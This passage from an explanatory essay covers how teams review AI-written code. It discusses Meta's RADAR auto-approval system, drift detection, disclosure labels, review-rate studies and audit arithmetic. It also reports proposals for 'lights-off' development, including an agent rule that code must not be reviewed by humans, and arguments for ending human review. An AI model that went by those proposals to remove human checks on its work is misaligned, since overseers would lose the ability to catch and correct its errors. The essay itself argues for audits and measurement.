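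Limits leave the waiting work with the author, who can decide which change matters most and keep improving the rest, but they don't add review capacity. They also slow careful contributors as much as careless ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research by Afroz and colleagues, who found that as AI-generated contributions increased, open-source projects merged about 18 percent fewer of the pull requests from one-time contributors than they otherwise would have. A project that adds barriers should check whether good newcomers can still contribute.

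### How Meta decides which changes need a person

A team can also save its reviewers' attention for the changes most likely to cause harm. The most detailed account of this comes from Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. Over a year, the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51 percent and the lines of code in each roughly doubled. Meta responded with a system called RADAR, which approves some changes without a human reviewer. A change goes through these steps:

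1. RADAR identifies where the change came from. Simple programs that make the same mechanical edit in many places can have blanket approval, and their changes skip the remaining checks on individual edits.
2. It checks whether the source is eligible. Many AI-written changes at Meta come from runbooks, which are preset instructions for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. Human authors need a suitable role and must belong to a team that responds to failures.
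3. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting law.
4. A machine-learning model scores the risk that the change will cause an incident. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5 percent. The usual threshold is 20 percent for AI sources and 50 percent for runbooks with a strong record.
5. A language model reads the code. It approves only if every edit falls into a safe category, such as formatting or extra logging, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security risk sends the change to a person.
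6. The change must also pass automated builds and tests.
7. An AI-written change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and merges. A human author can merge at once and have a colleague review the change afterwards. If it passes a stricter check, it needs no human review at all.

Daily limits keep any one runbook from submitting too many changes. AI-written changes face a looser risk threshold than human ones because each runbook does one narrow job and has a record of doing it, which makes its changes more predictable than a person's.

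RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when the paper appeared. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. These are excellent results, but RADAR selects changes that look unlikely to cause incidents. In an illustrative example from Adams and colleagues, the 10 percent of changes with the highest risk scores include 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90 percent would then have less than a tenth of the risky group's incident rate before any human or AI review.

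The paper doesn't compare RADAR's changes with equally low-risk ones that people reviewed, as a fair test would. The published rates also cover the 38 percent of changes that RADAR examined but did not merge itself. In RADAR's favour, experts who looked at each incident seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, although the footnote on this is ambiguous.

Meta later relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety didn't decline, but they give only one revert rate and one incident rate for the whole rollout, so readers can't compare the periods before and after.

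The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100 percent reduction would bring the time to zero. If human-reviewed changes took 330 percent longer, the reduction was about 77 percent. Median review time was 35 percent lower. Both figures compare changes that RADAR handled with changes that people reviewed, so some of the difference is presumably because RADAR handled simpler changes. Neither measures how much time RADAR would save on the same change.

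A company without Meta's records would struggle to build such a risk score. CodeRabbit uses its engineers' track records instead. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must have a person check their work until their record improves.

### Directing attention to intent and risk

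ARCTIC is meant to show people where to look when they review a large AI-written change. It first infers what the author wanted, mainly from the author's conversation with the coding agent. It then describes what the new code does, without using that conversation, and compares the two descriptions. The paper calls any mismatch "drift". Another component, Spotlight, ranks the places in the code that most need human review.

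Drift detection seems promising. The model matched a human judge's rating on a five-level drift scale for 64 percent of 118 changes, and most of its errors were off by one level. Authors who could see the drift score improved their next version by about 6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than authors who couldn't. But authors chose whether to use the interface that displayed the score, and the difference fell just short of significance in a second statistical test.

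Spotlight is much weaker. Among 208 changes with a known problem, its top five suggestions included the problem's location in about 10 percent, compared with 3 percent for Meta's existing AI reviewer. Some of the other suggestions may have pointed to real problems that nobody had recorded, but a reviewer who read only the highlighted code would usually miss the known one. Highlights could also narrow a reviewer's search, as the GPT-4 reviews seem to have done in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. For now, the highlights are a reasonable place to start reading, but they don't justify skipping the rest of the code.

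### Disclosing the use of AI

Disclosing AI use is supposed to help reviewers decide what to look for. One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues checks the logic of every condition in human-written code. Another said that if AI did the whole job, the reviewer must also ask whether the change is the right one to make.

Open-source projects increasingly require such statements. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 51 percent required disclosure and 74 percent required human involvement.

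A label saying that AI helped write a change becomes less informative as more people use AI. When nearly everyone does, the label doesn't distinguish an author who accepted a few suggested lines from one who never opened the file. At Microsoft, a one-sentence disclosure made no detectable difference to how engineers rated code. Labels also depend on authors being honest, which they have less reason to be if reviewers put labelled changes at the back of the queue, as 13 percent of respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* do with AI-written changes. It would be more useful for authors to say what they tested and who will maintain the code. In the same survey, 42 percent already look for evidence that a known person will maintain it.

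### Whether people need to read the code at all

Some companies want "lights-off" development, in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. The term comes from factories that need no lighting because nobody works in them. Newman and colleagues report that OpenAI and StrongDM have built such systems. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Newman and colleagues also cite guidelines from Debian, which produces a widely used operating system, and OWASP, a software-security organisation. Both sets of guidelines require human review of every pull request, for reasons of security and human responsibility.

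*The End of Code Review* argues for ending code review because agents can serve all its purposes more cheaply. It also argues that requiring a human to review agent-written code provides no meaningful assurance, and that human reviewers can't keep up. Some evidence partly supports the claim about assurance. At the company that doubled its output, about half of all pull requests received only a silent approval, which would still satisfy a rule requiring human review. AI reviewers also catch many bugs that people have missed.

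AI reviewers still miss many bugs. Even the best model on CRBugBench missed about a third of the bugs that had escaped human review, and a second model may miss the same ones. An agent that misreads a request can also repeat the mistake in its tests and its review. Removing the human reviewer is therefore safest where somebody has stated precisely what the program should do, or where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. A website's colour scheme meets the second condition, but a library on billions of devices doesn't, because a faulty release can stay in use for years.

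Taking responsibility for code is harder to automate than finding bugs. In the LeadDev survey, 48 percent of respondents said that if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, the person who requested the change is accountable. This was the most common answer, while 14 percent named the person who approved the change. Someone can accept responsibility for code without reading it, as managers have long done, but they need another way to know what it does.

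Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They are concerned with AI companies, where an unnoticed flaw could end up in the next model, but the point applies to any team that must repair its own software. A team could gain that understanding without reading every line, for example by discussing the design beforehand, or by having an agent explain the code and then test people's grasp of it. Supporters of lights-off development still need to show that such substitutes work. Compulsory review has a similar gap in evidence, since its defenders need to show that reviewers are really reading the code.

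### How many AI-written changes people still read

The answer varies widely with what researchers count. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61.4 percent, a review by AI alone for 22.7 percent, and visible human participation in 15.9 percent. (The text also gives 40.34 percent as the share of reviewed pull requests that had both human and AI reviewers. The paper's own counts give 31.09 percent.)

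The low overall rate of 15.9 percent depends heavily on which projects are in the data. In projects that received both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of AI-written pull requests and 30.8 percent of human-written ones. In the remaining projects, the figure for AI-written pull requests works out at about 10 percent. Duma and colleagues also count a silent approval as no review, so people may have read more than the records show.

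The content of human comments differed more between AI-written and human-written pull requests than the rate of human participation did. On AI-written pull requests, 26 percent of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. People who give such instructions may not have examined the code.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14 percent, by early 2026. But in 40.1 percent of cases, the only person who examined the agent's work was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5 percent for human-written pull requests. Independent review can therefore look more or less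 common for agents' work than for people's, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. Counting them exaggerates how much independent checking takes place, because the developer is answerable for the change and so is in effect its author.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22 percent less effort into comments on particular lines. The typical pull request did not get smaller, and approval of human-written ones fell in the same projects. Experienced reviewers may have learned when to trust an agent, or they may have stopped looking closely. The data can't show which, because it doesn't include a count of defects that got past review.

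These findings are compatible. People may now be reviewing more agent-written changes but checking each one less thoroughly. The share of changes with a human review would then be a misleading measure of how much checking people do.

### What a team should measure

A team that changes its review process needs to know whether more faults get through, but few find out. In the LeadDev survey, 22 percent of respondents said their organisations track escaped defects, while 30 percent said theirs track how much AI they use. Another 24 percent said theirs track no review metrics.

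Counts of escaped defects are most useful when a team separates them by severity and by how the change was approved. RADAR's changes had a third of the usual revert rate but a fiftieth of the usual incident rate, and a combined figure would have hidden most of that difference. Serious failures are also so rare that a small team may see none for months even if its checking has got worse, so minor defects give an earlier warning.

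Teams can detect problems even earlier by tracking review depth. They can record how many changes an independent person read, how many were approved without comment, and how long reviewers spent on high-risk code. They should count instructions to agents separately from comments on the code. None of these figures should become a target, because a reviewer who must leave a comment can just write "looks good". They are more useful as a reason to investigate, for instance when approvals without comment suddenly double for payment code.

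Automatically approved changes have no human review to measure, so a team has to audit a random sample of them. Bodkin and colleagues propose random audits in which developers must explain their work without help from AI, and their arithmetic also applies to audits for defects. If a share f of changes is faulty, the chance that n audits include at least one faulty change is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last two extend the calculation to rarer faults.

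| Share of changes that are faulty | Audits for a 50% chance of catching one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

A few dozen audits are enough to reveal a process that has broken down, but they provide almost no information about a fault that affects one change in a thousand. The figures in the table also hold only if auditors recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, the team needs about twice as many audits. Sampling risky parts of the code more heavily makes sense, as long as some audits remain random so that the team can estimate the overall fault rate.

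Auditors should also read some human-approved changes, without knowing which changes people approved. Otherwise a team that finds faults in 2 percent of its automatic approvals can't tell whether people would have done better. The team can learn more by randomly picking a few percent of the changes that qualify for automatic approval and sending them to a human reviewer before they merge. It would then be comparing two groups that carried the same risk at the start, a comparison missing from Meta's results.
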